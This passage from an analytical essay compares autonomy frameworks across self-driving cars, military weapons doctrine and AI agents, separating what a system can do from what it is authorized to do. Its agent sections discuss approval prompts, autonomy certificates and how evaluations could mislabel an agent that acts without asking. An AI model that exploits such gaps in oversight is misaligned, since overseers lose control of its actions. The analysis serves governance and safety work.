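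These modes separate the first two situations, which SAE puts together at Level 4. The car with a safety driver is in testing, and the empty car is in autonomous operation. The consumer version doesn't fit any mode well. Koopman would limit supervised automation to keeping lane and speed on highways, because he considers it too dangerous to have ordinary drivers supervise a car that turns at intersections. Selling such a car would therefore show up as a problem under his scheme, whereas under SAE's it is classified as Level 2.

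The drawback is that Koopman's modes include opinions about who ought to pay and what companies ought to sell. A legislature may disagree with those opinions, and the modes would then not accurately describe driving on its roads. By contrast, people who disagree about liability can still agree that a feature is at SAE Level 3.

Defenders of J3016 also point out that a level is meant to be read together with an operational design domain. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide to the standard, says that a developer who states both "makes a promise to the public" about what the feature can do. This description is useful because people can hold a company to a promise. But the company makes the promise about its own product, and someone else has to decide whether to believe it and allow the car on the road.

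Barbara Wendling, who chaired the J3016 committee, preferred to keep the document general. In SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021), she compared it to a constitution, under which other SAE groups could write more specific definitions. In *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026) studied how drivers, manufacturers and policymakers use the levels. They found a mismatch between what J3016 covers and what these groups need, but also concluded that proposing a clearly better scheme is "far from straightforward". J3016's ISO counterpart, ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), is listed as a standard "to be revised", so a revision may come anyway.

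### How Britain authorizes a self-driving car

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, which doesn't use the SAE levels, deals with ability, permission and responsibility separately and in that order.

The first step is the self-driving test, which a vehicle passes if its maker intended a feature to let it travel autonomously and it can do so "safely and legally". Traveling autonomously means that equipment controls the vehicle and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. The test applies to particular places and circumstances, so a car might pass on motorways and fail in city streets. The maker's intent is enough for an SAE level, but for this test the government must also judge the vehicle's ability.

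If a car passes the test, the Secretary of State, the responsible government minister, "may" authorize it to drive itself on the road, but doesn't have to. The authorization must name the feature, explain how to switch it on and off, and specify where and when it meets the test. The authorization takes effect when it enters a public register.

The minister can change, suspend or withdraw the authorization without the company's consent, for example because the vehicle committed a traffic infraction. A car can therefore lose its authorization while its software stays the same.

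Every authorization also needs an *authorised self-driving entity*, a company or person with general responsibility for ensuring that the vehicle keeps passing the test. This entity must be reputable, financially sound and capable of the job, and the register must identify it. SAE's levels have no equivalent, since a manufacturer can assign a level without naming anyone as responsible for the car.

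If the feature needs a person on board, that person is the *user-in-charge*, who sits where they could take control but isn't driving. Under Part 2 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the user-in-charge commits no offense if the car speeds or runs a red light while the feature is on. They lose this immunity if they tamper with the car to make the feature work outside its authorized conditions. They must still be fit and qualified to drive, and they remain responsible for matters such as unpaid tolls.

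The Act addresses the weak point of Level 3, when the car has to hand control back to the user. The car issues a "transition demand" and must give the user enough time to prepare and take over. It must keep driving safely and legally during that time, and it must deal safely with a user who never responds. The user's immunity normally ends with the transition period, but the user is still protected if the car then breaks the rules because it failed to handle the missing response safely.

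If the minister withdraws the car's authorization and the user couldn't reasonably have known, the Act gives the user the same legal protection as before. The user doesn't become accountable for the car's driving.

Some features do not need anyone on board who could take over. For those journeys, a licensed *no-user-in-charge operator* must detect and respond to problems. Running a car with nobody in a position to control it is a crime unless an authorized feature is on and a licensed operator oversees the journey. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or life if the car kills someone.

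Most of this isn't in force yet. The minister can't authorize any vehicle until a statement of safety principles takes effect, and the government was consulting on ten draft principles until September 9, 2026. CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* puts full implementation in the second half of 2027. According to the *Automated Vehicles Act implementation programme*, the government intends that, once the scheme is running, companies will be able to market a vehicle as automated only if it is authorized.

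One part of the Act has started early. Since May 15, 2026, companies have been able to apply for permits for automated passenger services, under rules described in Digital Policy Alert's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations 2026 enter into force*. Any safety driver needs a taxi or private hire license during the pilot period. Leggett (2026), in *Wayve and Uber launch autonomous rides in London*, reported the start of one such service in September. Under the Act's definition, though, a ride isn't autonomous while somebody in the car is watching the road and ready to intervene.

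### California's separate permits

California authorizes self-driving cars in stages. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues one permit for testing with a safety driver, another for testing without one, and a third for deployment, which lets a company offer its cars to the public. To carry paying passengers, a company also needs a permit from the state's Public Utilities Commission.

The DMV uses the SAE levels to help determine who may apply for a permit, but it is the permit that gives permission. A company that wants to test without a driver has to certify that its cars are at Level 4 or 5. A Level 2 car needs none of these permits, because California law doesn't count a car as autonomous if a human has to monitor it. Koopman worries about this gap because a company can avoid the permits by telling its customers to supervise.

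The three situations therefore look quite different in law, even though two of them have the same SAE level.

| Situation | SAE level | California | Britain, once the Act is fully in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company tests the car with a safety driver | 4 | Permit for testing with a driver | No authorization; the safety driver is legally the driver |
| The car drives with nobody on board | 4 | Permit for driverless testing or deployment | Authorized feature and licensed operator |
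| Consumers buy the car and have to supervise it | 2 | No autonomous-vehicle permit | No authorization; the person supervising is legally the driver |

Cruise, a company owned mostly by General Motors, lost part of its authority to operate in California in October 2023. A human driver had hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and thrown her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car struck her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over.

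The DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing after finding that the cars weren't safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. But it left the permit for testing with a safety driver in place, so Cruise could still test the same cars, which remained Level 4, on the same streets with a person behind the wheel.

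## Does military doctrine treat autonomy as an ability or as a grant of authority?

When California suspended Cruise's permits, it changed what the cars were allowed to do but not their SAE level. Military definitions of autonomy also mostly describe what a machine can do, while its authority to fire comes from approvals, rules and orders that people issue. Definitions that depend on how someone intends to use the weapon mix ability with authority, as does the everyday vocabulary of military autonomy.

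### Loops and graded scales

That vocabulary places a human in, on or out of a decision "loop". With a human *in* the loop, the weapon can't attack until a person approves the target. With a human *on* the loop, it attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With the human *out of* the loop, nobody can intervene once the weapon is active. The first two roughly match levels 5 (approval) and 6 (veto) on Sheridan and Verplank's scale.

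A weapon can move from one loop category to another without anybody changing the rules, even though the loop terms seem to describe authority. Suppose an operator supervises an armed drone by radio and may call off any attack. If the enemy jams the radio, the operator still has the authority to call off an attack but can't, so the human is out of the loop even though no commander authorized that.

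Speed can have a similar effect. Since the 1980s, the US Army's Patriot missile system and the Navy's close-in guns have been able to detect and fire at incoming threats faster than any human, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*, by former Pentagon official Michael Horowitz and former Pentagon adviser Lauren Kahn. A sailor supervising such a gun may have the authority to stop it from firing but too little time to do so.

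An article in War on the Rocks, a defense policy outlet, criticizes the loop terms for implying continuous human oversight that even conventional weapons lack. A soldier can't call back an artillery shell, yet nobody considers it autonomous. The article would emphasize the person who authorizes force before deployment.

Other schemes grade machines on a scale. In 2003, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology set up a working group that produced ALFUS (Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems). ALFUS rates a robot on its independence from humans, the complexity of its missions and the complexity of its environment. For example, a robot that crosses an empty parking lot without help would rate high on independence and low on the other two, while one that searches a collapsed building under close human control would rate nearly the opposite.

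ALFUS is mainly a measure of ability, and its developers called the combined result "contextual autonomous capability". Authority can still affect the rating for independence. If evaluators score independence by counting how often an operator steps in, they conflate ability with authority, because a robot that can't choose a route will get the same low score as one that can but must wait for approval at every turn.

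### The Defense Science Board's case against levels

*The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), a task force report from the Defense Science Board, which advises the US secretary of defense, recommended that the Pentagon abandon levels of autonomy. The task force had reviewed many Pentagon-funded studies of levels and found them counterproductive.

The task force argued that levels of autonomy focus attention on the computer, when success depends on how the computer and its operator work together. As a result, designers build sophisticated functions but leave gaps that the military has to fill with extra staff. Levels also imply that machine intelligence comes in discrete steps and that a vehicle can stay at one level for a whole mission.

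A surveillance drone can be at several levels of autonomy at once, and the combination changes during the flight. It may follow its route automatically while one person points the camera and another decides where to look next. If it loses its radio link, it may return to base with no human help. According to the task force, Sheridan's levels described how a human and a computer were interacting at a given moment, but planners had misread them as milestones for developing better machines.

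The Board's replacement has designers examine a system from three views:

- **The people involved:** which mental tasks the vehicle operator, the team leader and the mission commander each share with a computer or hand over to it.
- **The timeline:** how that division changes as the mission begins, proceeds and ends, including when something unexpected happens.
- **The trade-offs:** what the whole system loses when automation improves one part of it. For example, software that finds the best plan for expected conditions may cope badly with a surprise.

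This framework records who does what in much more detail than an autonomy level can, but it gives less detail on who *may* do it. The timeline view includes "specifying permissible delegation of authority and bounds on actions", but only as one kind of planning before a mission. One of the five trade-offs is labeled "responsibility", but it is about balancing short-term and long-term goals, not about who answers for a bad outcome.

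The Board also defines autonomy inconsistently. It first defines it as "a capability (or a set of capabilities)" that makes an action automatic or self-governing within programmed limits. Later it states that "a capability that is delegated to the machine is considered autonomous". If a squadron's drones can land themselves but the squadron requires its pilots to land them by hand, the landing function is autonomous under the first definition but not the second, because nobody has delegated the landing to the machine.

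### What Directive 3000.09 defines

The Pentagon first issued its policy on autonomous weapons four months after the Board's report. The current public version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is better known as Directive 3000.09. It uses categories instead of numbered levels. It counts a weapon system as autonomous if, once switched on, it "can select and engage targets" without further operator input. This includes weapons that a human supervises and can override.

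The word "can" makes this a definition of ability. A weapon that can choose and attack targets by itself meets the definition even if no commander ever lets it. A semi-autonomous weapon, by contrast, "is intended to only engage" targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. It may find, track and rank targets and time the shot, as long as the operator decides which ones to attack. Since one definition depends on ability and the other on intended use, the same weapon can fit both.

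Anduril's Altius drone may be able to do more than it is authorized to do. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 Just Security article, describes it as able to carry out a whole mission by itself. Anduril has marketed it as having an operator on the loop, who supervises and can intervene, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must approve each attack. The article concludes that a weapon's autonomy depends on both its technical capacity and "the choice to let it do so".

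Many people use "autonomy" to describe both ability and authority on a single scale, but this makes the labels ambiguous. "Semi-autonomous", for example, doesn't show whether the Altius can't choose targets or isn't allowed to.

A semi-autonomous weapon is exempt from the directive's special senior review, provided nobody intends it to have an autonomous mode. As with the SAE levels, the classification depends on intent. To guard against misuse of this exemption, the directive makes the military's top operational commanders responsible for keeping such weapons within their exempt uses, and requires the commanders to get specific approval for any other use.

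### Who authorizes an autonomous weapon?

The definition of an autonomous weapon doesn't give anyone permission to use one. Permission comes from a series of separate decisions.

| Decision | Who makes it | What it settles |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before development | Two under secretaries of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Whether formal development may begin |
| Approval before fielding | The vice chairman and two under secretaries, one of them different | Whether the weapon may enter operational use |
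| Waiver | The deputy secretary of defense | Whether an urgent military need justifies skipping the senior review |
| Rules of engagement | Military and civilian leaders | When forces may use force, and against what |
| Order to use the weapon | A commander | Whether to use it in a particular operation |

The senior reviewers look at ability before they grant authority. They check that the weapon can complete an attack within the time and area its commander intends, and that it will stop or request operator input if it can't. They also need realistic test results and a legal review before the weapon is fielded. An approval covers particular algorithms, missions, environments, targets and expected enemy countermeasures. A substantial change in any of these can require a new approval, so a weapon may need one for a new mission even if its software is the same.

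Some defensive weapons are exempt from the senior review because of how the military uses them. One exemption covers supervised weapons that protect bases or crewed vehicles from sudden or massed attacks, as long as they select only equipment as targets, not people. A ship's automatic gun could qualify when it shoots down missiles, but a commander would need senior approval to have the same gun select soldiers on a beach as targets.

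A waiver removes the requirement for senior review, but the law of war and the directive's general rules on design and testing still apply.

This structure helps explain how two seemingly conflicting statements can both be true. The War on the Rocks article notes that the directive does not prohibit any type of autonomous weapon. Just Security interprets it to mean that the United States does not currently authorize any offensive, fully autonomous weapons. A weapon that needs approval and hasn't received it is unauthorized even if no rule bans its type.

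### How air-defense crews change authority

In US and NATO practice, a commander can change an air-defense unit's authority without changing the weapon. The commander assigns each unit a *weapons control status*, which determines what the crew may fire at.

| Status | Aircraft identified as hostile | Unidentified aircraft | Aircraft identified as friendly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons hold | No | No | No |
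| Weapons tight | Yes | No | No |
| Weapons free | Yes | Yes | No |

Under weapons hold, the crew may still fire in self-defense or on a direct order.

Suppose a Patriot battery detects an aircraft that doesn't respond to the electronic signal used to recognize friendly planes. Under weapons free, the crew may fire at it. If the commander then switches to weapons tight because friendly planes are returning, the crew may no longer fire unless it identifies the aircraft as hostile. The radar, missiles, software and crew haven't changed, and neither has the battery's category under Directive 3000.09.

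A different setting controls how much the computer does. Patriot can wait for an operator to launch a missile, or it can launch automatically unless the operator stops it. A battery can be in automatic mode with permission to fire at very few targets, or in manual mode with permission to fire at many, so a single autonomy level could not show both its mode and its permission to fire.

Weapons control status still depends on the ability to identify targets correctly. During the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, a Patriot battery mistook a returning British Tornado jet for a radar-homing missile. The crew fired in what it believed was self-defense, and both airmen died. A stricter status might not have prevented this, since even weapons hold permits firing in self-defense. The Defense Science Board, citing research on Patriot, linked friendly-fire deaths to new kinds of failure in more autonomous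 systems.

### What are "appropriate levels of human judgment"?

Directive 3000.09 requires weapon designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Its glossary does not define this phrase, though it does define "failure" and "operating state". Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, has criticized the Pentagon for leaving the phrase undefined. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) also notes that the phrase "has lacked a clear definition".

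The US government deliberately left the phrase open. A 2018 government paper, quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, calls "appropriate" a flexible term because no single level of judgment suits every situation. A ship's crew under missile attack may have seconds to decide, while officers planning a strike on a building may have days. US allies use similar language. Britain's standard is "appropriate human oversight" and NATO's is "appropriate levels of judgment and care", according to The Cove, an Australian Army website.

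Horowitz and Kahn's account of autonomy supports this flexibility. They describe autonomy as a spectrum that depends on both the technology and the choices people make in using a weapon, so they think the useful question is how autonomous a weapon is. If they are right, requiring the same human involvement for every weapon would be too strict for some and too loose for others.

That is a good argument against a fixed number of approvals or seconds, but it doesn't explain how to decide whether the judgment in a particular case was enough. The directive contains some requirements that an inspector could check, such as limits on the time and area of an attack, clear controls and trained operators, but these mostly establish that a person *could* exercise judgment. The directive also repeats an ethical principle that personnel "will exercise appropriate levels of judgment and care". This principle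 concerns what people actually do, but it also relies on the undefined word "appropriate".

Human Rights Watch is therefore right that the directive lacks a clear standard for the people who authorize autonomous weapons. But the directive doesn't confuse ability with authority, since it keeps approvals and orders separate from the definition of an autonomous weapon.

### The debate over definitions in 2026

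The definitions became a public issue in February 2026, when the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic fell out over, among other things, the use of the company's model Claude in fully autonomous weapons. According to Horowitz and Kahn, the dispute was partly about terms, because Anthropic's chief executive used "fully autonomous weapons" to mean something different from what the Pentagon means by "autonomous weapon systems".

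On June 5, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) required the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year. The memorandum mentions both the "rapidly evolving capabilities" of AI and the need for systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". The deadline passed on September 3, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the update.

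Just Security called for the update to clarify what counts as a "specific target group", since a semi-autonomous weapon may attack a group that an operator has selected. The directive gives "a particular formation of enemy tanks" as an example. Suppose a commander sends a swarm of drones to attack such a formation, but the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. The drones may be able to find the tanks one by one, but it isn't clear that the commander's approval still covers attacking them.

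The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, wanted a bigger change. Its paper *Defining Autonomy* defends the directive's focus on what a system does rather than what it is made of, but objects that people apply it mainly to drones and missiles. Software can now combine sensor data, assign targets and direct many drones at once. CSIS would therefore count any software as an autonomous weapon if it is "capable of selecting and engaging targets" without further human intervention.

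Horowitz and Kahn instead distinguish the decision to start an operation, the choice of targets, and the use of a weapon against them. They place software that recommends targets in the second stage and don't consider it a weapon, because humans decide whether to proceed and then pass the targets to the people who operate the weapons.

The two positions would differ most over software that could order a strike by itself but has to wait for a person's approval. CSIS's wording would make it an autonomous weapon because it has the ability, while Horowitz and Kahn could still treat it as decision support because a human has the authority. CSIS's approach has the advantage of bringing the software under review before anyone removes the approval step. However, its category would include systems under quite different degrees of human control, so the record would also have to state what each one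 is allowed to do.

### The Senate's rules and the new command

The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the annual defense bill, finished on June 10, is more detailed. The Arms Control Association reports that it would write the existing review process into law. It would also require human supervision, a way to intervene or stop the weapon, and records of the data and logic behind target selection. The draft would create a separate database of failures and near misses, and ban the use of AI or autonomy for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

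The draft would require the Pentagon to "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment". This goes further than requiring that weapons be designed to allow judgment, though it keeps the disputed word "appropriate". The draft largely follows a bill from Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, which would make it policy to "maximize uses of autonomy" while providing "continuous and rigorous human oversight" (Office of Senator Coons, 2026).

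Continuous oversight could be hard to combine with weapons that have to work when the enemy jams communications. If it means that a person watches every attack, it would rule out some of the uses that the War on the Rocks article presents as most important, but it would rule out much less if it only means that people remain responsible throughout an operation. The wording of the Senate's draft leaves a good deal open on this point, even though Horowitz and Kahn criticize the draft for dozens of pages of "micro-level regulation".

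The Pentagon is reorganizing the forces that would use these weapons. On September 30, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to unite the military's scattered drone programs. A November 30 memo sets a January 7, 2027 deadline for nominating a commander (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The command is supposed to reach initial operating capability by October 1, 2027.

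A new command of this kind needs authorization from Congress. If Congress doesn't pass the legislation, the memo allows the defense secretary to "delegate available authorities as necessary". These authorities are powers held by people and offices, such as the power to buy equipment. Officials could use them to put many more autonomous weapons into service, but the powers alone wouldn't permit any weapon to choose its own targets.

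### Does approval show that someone exercised judgment?

In the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on February 28, 2026, a strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Newsweek reported in November that US forces had used Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system, to help strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Press reports citing US officials attribute the school strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, and the Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26.

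The causes are still in dispute, so the case can't establish that either the software or a particular officer failed. If an officer approved the target, the approval would show that someone with authority allowed the strike, but not whether the officer knew how old the intelligence was, had time to check it or felt free to refuse.

An investigator also couldn't tell from the pace of the strikes whether an approval involved real thought. A thousand targets in a day is about one every 86 seconds, but many people can review targets at the same time, and some may have spent weeks on a target before the war. The investigator would need to know what information the officer saw, how long the review took, and how often the same officer rejected a recommendation. The Senate's draft would preserve the data and logic behind the selection of a target, but a record of how the machine chose the target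 might not include the officer's reasons for approving it.

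## How do the new frameworks for AI agents separate the two?

The Pentagon's directive separates the definition of an autonomous weapon from the approvals needed to use one. Some newer frameworks try to make a similar separation for AI agents, though not all in the same way. Feng and colleagues separate an agent's autonomy from its capability, and treat autonomy as a choice its developer makes. Zheng and colleagues give each system at ExxonMobil one rank for what it can do and another for what it may do. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) separates who reviews an agent's work from how far its tools reach.

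### One agent at five levels

Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user. They name each level after the role left to the user, who may be a person or another AI agent. To show that the level can change while ability stays the same, they imagine one agent with a fixed model, tools and computer. At every level, the user makes the same request for help understanding how generative AI has affected the US economy since 2022.

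| Level | User's role | How the agent handles the request | Control the user must have |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | Suggests searches and summarizes reports while the user plans the research | Starting or approving each action |
| L2 | Collaborator | Drafts a plan, then shares the work with the user | Taking over at any time |
| L3 | Consultant | Does most of the work and asks which topics to explore further | Giving detailed feedback |
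| L4 | Approver | Chooses the sources and data, and asks only for things like passwords or a final sign-off | Approving consequential actions |
| L5 | Observer | Produces the whole report alone | An emergency off switch |

By the two-step test for conflation, the levels in these definitions track what the agent may do without asking, not its skill. The level falls if the developer adds approval prompts, but stays the same if the developer installs a better model and leaves the prompts and controls alone.

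Users, as well as developers, decide how much authority an agent has. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks for approval before each action by default, but users can turn the prompts off. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), newer users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The same product therefore had different amounts of authority depending on who was using it.

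Experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Someone who turns off approval prompts but watches and interrupts is hard to place on the scale. They no longer approve actions, but they have more control than an L5 observer, who can only shut the agent down. Each level combines how often the agent asks with what the user can do without being asked, so none of the five describes an agent that never asks but lets the user take over at any moment, even though a developer could build one.

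In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) applied the levels to 30 widely used agents and often had to give a range. They put OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent at L2 to L4. HubSpot's Breeze, which businesses use to build their own agents, is at L1 to L3 while someone sets up an agent, but at L5 once events such as a database change trigger the agent automatically. A level seems to fit one task in one deployment better than a whole product.

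### Autonomy certificates

Feng and colleagues also propose *autonomy certificates*, digital documents that state the highest level at which an agent may operate. A certificate would cover one set of technical specifications (such as the model, prompts and tools) in one environment.

To get a certificate, the developer would give a working agent to an outside body, such as a government institute or a nonprofit. The developer would also submit an "autonomy case", evidence that the agent behaves at the claimed level and no higher. The outside body would run its own private tests, then either issue the certificate or ask for changes. The certificate would need renewal if, for example, the developer later added a tool that can edit a database.

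Other developers could read the certificate before connecting their own agents to the certified agent. A team of only L1 agents would wait for instructions, while a team of L5 agents might communicate so little that people would struggle to steer or audit it.

A certificate would not replace a grant of authority from the principal. If Emily told her mail agent only to make suggestions, it wouldn't be allowed to delete anything, even with an L4 certificate. The certificate also limits only what the agent does without being asked. Feng and colleagues point out that an L5 agent that can earn money by itself and an L4 agent that can do so once its user approves pose similar risks if the L4 agent needs only a simple approval.

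The harder problem is determining an agent's level. Feng and colleagues suggest an "assisted evaluation", which assigns a level based on the kind of help the agent needs to pass a set of tasks. The agent first attempts the tasks with no help. If it reaches the pass mark, it is at L5. If it fails, a user offers approvals and rejections in the next round, then advice, and then more direct help, until the agent passes.

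This procedure makes the level depend on capability again. A better model needs less help, so it would get a higher level even if the developer hadn't changed when the agent asks for approval. More worryingly, an agent that is bad at its job and never asks before acting would fail alone, pass with a lot of help, and so get a low level. A buyer might take this to mean that the agent checks with its user, when it would actually make its mistakes unsupervised.

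Evaluators could avoid this by recording whether the agent stops at the actions that need approval, regardless of whether it completes the task. Feng and colleagues come close to this when they write that evaluators should measure the involvement "requested by an agent", but their procedure measures the help the agent needs to pass.

### Choosing a level when mistakes have consequences

Feng and colleagues recommend L1 for high-stakes tasks that demand expertise, and L4 for work with many low-stakes decisions. They think L5 may be justified where the agent can't affect the outside world. But as Zheng and colleagues point out, Feng's group offers no procedure for weighing the consequences of a particular choice.

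Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026) try to supply one in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*. (Their ARC is unrelated to Eide and Holt's scheme for robots.) An assessor picks one of Feng and colleagues' autonomy levels, then scores the agent from 1 to 3 on each of twelve factors, including its authority to act, the systems it reaches and whether people can undo its actions. A 3 on any factor, or an autonomy level of L5, puts the agent in the high-risk tier whatever its other scores.

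The rule for L5 is too blunt. Feng and colleagues' calculator agent would probably be at L5, so it would count as high-risk no matter how harmless it is.

The twelve scores are more informative, but they depend heavily on the assessor. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that scoring is subjective. They describe "transaction agents" as able to carry out payments and purchases, yet their illustrative scoring gives these agents a 1 for authority to act, the rubric's score for "read-only or advisory" systems only. Full authority to execute transactions should get a 3, and that change alone would move the agents from the medium tier to the high one.

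### ExxonMobil's decision procedure

Zheng and colleagues added two sets of ranks for agents to ExxonMobil's existing review process for AI projects, which included risk questionnaires and trained advisers. The phrases in quotation marks are their informal names for the human's role.

| Rank | Capability (C): what the system can do | Allowed autonomy (A): what it may do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recognize patterns or do simple reasoning when called | Do one limited task each time a human calls it ("hands on") |
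| 2 | Reason well enough to help people decide | Advise, while humans carry everything out ("instructions on") |
| 3 | Plan, use tools and complete a task that a human defines | Carry out a workflow under supervision ("eyes on") |
| 4 | Plan and complete open-ended work from a goal | Pursue a goal within fixed limits, with nobody supervising each step ("mind on") |
| 5 | Run a whole operation, monitoring itself and adapting | Make decisions under policies that humans set beforehand ("mind off") |

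Reviewers assign the two ranks in order:

1. They rate the system's capability, which caps the allowed rank (at A3 for a C3 system, for example).
2. They consider the possible impact, whether people can reverse the system's actions, who is accountable, and what safeguards exist.
3. They ask whether the risk is acceptable at the rank they have in mind. If it isn't, they consider a lower one, down to A1.
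4. If even A1 is too risky, the company shouldn't deploy the system in its current form, and the developers have to redesign it.

In the third step, reviewers weigh the consequences using ExxonMobil's existing questionnaires. Zheng and colleagues tell other organizations to use their own risk assessments or create some. Their procedure, unlike Feng and colleagues' framework, requires someone to consider risk before granting authority, but it doesn't explain how to assess that risk.

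### A data-repair system and an oilfield adviser

Zheng and colleagues describe two systems that the company has deployed. One is the data-repair system that they rate C4 and run at A3. A user can ask it to "find and fix data gaps" in a platform that collects readings from drilling sensors. One component looks for gaps, another reads the logs to work out the cause, and a third starts a repair job. Each component would rate only C3 by itself. The whole system rates C4 because it breaks a goal into steps and coordinates the components to reach it. It falls short of C5 because it doesn't continuously monitor itself and adapt.

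The company decided against A4 because an unsupervised repair job could introduce unnoticed errors, corrupt other data or waste a lot of computing power. Zheng and colleagues consider A3 safe enough because engineers can check the system's output against the actual data and reverse the repairs. Each component also takes only three or four reasoning steps, which leaves less room for errors to build up. The software limits how many times it can repeat a step and keeps a log that nobody can alter. Supervision is still important because engineers can't reverse an error until somebody finds it.

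The other system advises engineers who run oil and gas wells. They have about 20,000 free-form field reports to review each year, and a wrong conclusion could endanger workers or expensive equipment. The system can search databases and operating procedures, interpret engineering drawings, and calculate the size of equipment a well needs.

It rates C3 because it sends each question to one specialized component and doesn't plan for an open-ended goal. It could technically run at A3, but the company allows only A2, so it makes recommendations and humans take every consequential decision and action.

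The reasons are nearly the opposite of those for the data-repair system. Engineers have no independent record to check the adviser's conclusions against, and interpreting them correctly often takes experience that nobody has written down. Physical actions are also hard to undo. A crew that installs equipment of the wrong size deep in a well can't simply reverse the decision. At A2, a mistake is a bad recommendation, which an engineer has a chance to catch.

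The more capable system has more authority here, but not because it is more capable. If developers improved the oilfield adviser to C4, its conclusions would be just as hard to check and a badly fitted well just as hard to fix, so the case for A2 would remain. Zheng and colleagues expect that some narrow, reversible tasks could move to A3 as the software for verifying results improves. The adviser could stay at C3 when that happens.

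Both systems run one rank below their maximum, but Zheng and colleagues say this isn't a rule. A company may use the highest rank a system's capability allows if it understands the risks and manages them well.

### Problems with the allowed ranks

Zheng and colleagues use capability to limit a system's authority, but they also say a less capable system may get more freedom if its scope is narrow. These statements are compatible if the second means only that a C3 system at A3 can have more freedom than a C4 system at A2, but they conflict if a less capable system ever needs more freedom than its own limit permits.

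Many simple systems act on their own. Zheng and colleagues give a pattern-recognition model as an example of C1, so a simple spam filter would probably be C1 too. Its ceiling would be A1, where it acts only when a person calls it. Yet spam filters move messages all day without anyone's approval, and circuit breakers cut the power the same way. A better ceiling would depend on whether the system does its particular task well enough, since a spam filter doesn't need to be able to plan.

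The allowed ranks also combine several things that can vary separately. From A1 to A5, human control becomes less direct, the agent's scope grows from one task to the whole organization, its actions become harder to reverse, and the organization accepts responsibility for broader failures.

Suppose Emily gives her agent a standing instruction to archive newsletters and never looks at what it archives. She has delegated the task completely, but it affects only one mailbox and is easy to undo. A3 permits reversible actions without approval, but it assumes somebody is supervising. A4 and A5 don't require anyone to watch, but Zheng and colleagues intend them for work that affects whole systems or organizations and may be irreversible. A reviewer would have to choose either A3, which would record supervision that isn't happening, or a higher level, which would call for far more justification than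 archiving newsletters needs.

An agent's allowed rank can become wrong even if nobody changes its authority. For example, the data-repair system might be allowed to run certain jobs without approval because a backup makes them reversible. If the backup stops working, those jobs no longer meet the conditions for A3. The company would have to notice this and either restrict the agent or reclassify it.

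Ranking grants on a single ladder also requires that people can always say which of two is larger. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* drops this requirement. It defines A ⪯ B to mean that grant A is no more permissive than grant B in any respect, and allows pairs where neither A ⪯ B nor B ⪯ A is true. For example, one grant might let Emily's agent delete promotions but send nothing, while another lets it send replies but delete nothing. Neither grant is higher than the other, so ranking them would hide the difference that matters to her.

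### Separating review from reach

Safin and Balta write about settings, such as public administration, where the law may require human oversight. They take their autonomy levels from Feng and colleagues, but in their version the human can still intervene at L5. They add a second scale for *agency*, by which they mean what an agent can perceive and affect through its tools and data.

| Level | Autonomy: the human's part | Agency: the agent's reach |
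|---|---|---|
| L1 | Commands each small task | Only the text that someone supplies |
| L2 | Works back and forth with the agent | Local tools, with no access to outside systems |
| L3 | Confirms the agent's plans | Outside sources that it can read but not change |
| L4 | Approves consequential actions | Outside records, with changes that are cheap to undo |
| L5 | Monitors and can step in | Outside records, with changes that are costly to undo |

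An agent that can update government records but acts only when an official triggers each step has high agency and low autonomy. An agent that scans new legislation all day and writes briefings about it has high autonomy but needs only read access. On a single scale, both might fall near the middle, though they need quite different safeguards.

One of Safin and Balta's worked examples is an agent that sorts incoming documents for a public-sector organization. It reads PDFs, emails and receipts, decides which department should handle each one, writes a summary and a justification, and emails the item to that department. The developers blocked any changes to records beyond this job.

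The agent's agency is L4 because it can send email. Safin and Balta count a misdirected email as reversible, since the recipient can notice the mistake. That is debatable, and Anthropic uses an email to a customer as its example of an irreversible action.

The agent's level of autonomy depends on the document. Its designers considered having an expert approve every email, but dropped this from the working version as the sorting became more accurate. Now the agent sends a document without approval if its confidence is above a set threshold (L5). Below the threshold, it passes the document to an expert (L4). The threshold therefore determines what the agent is authorized to send on its own, and the organization could raise or lower it without changing anything else about the agent.

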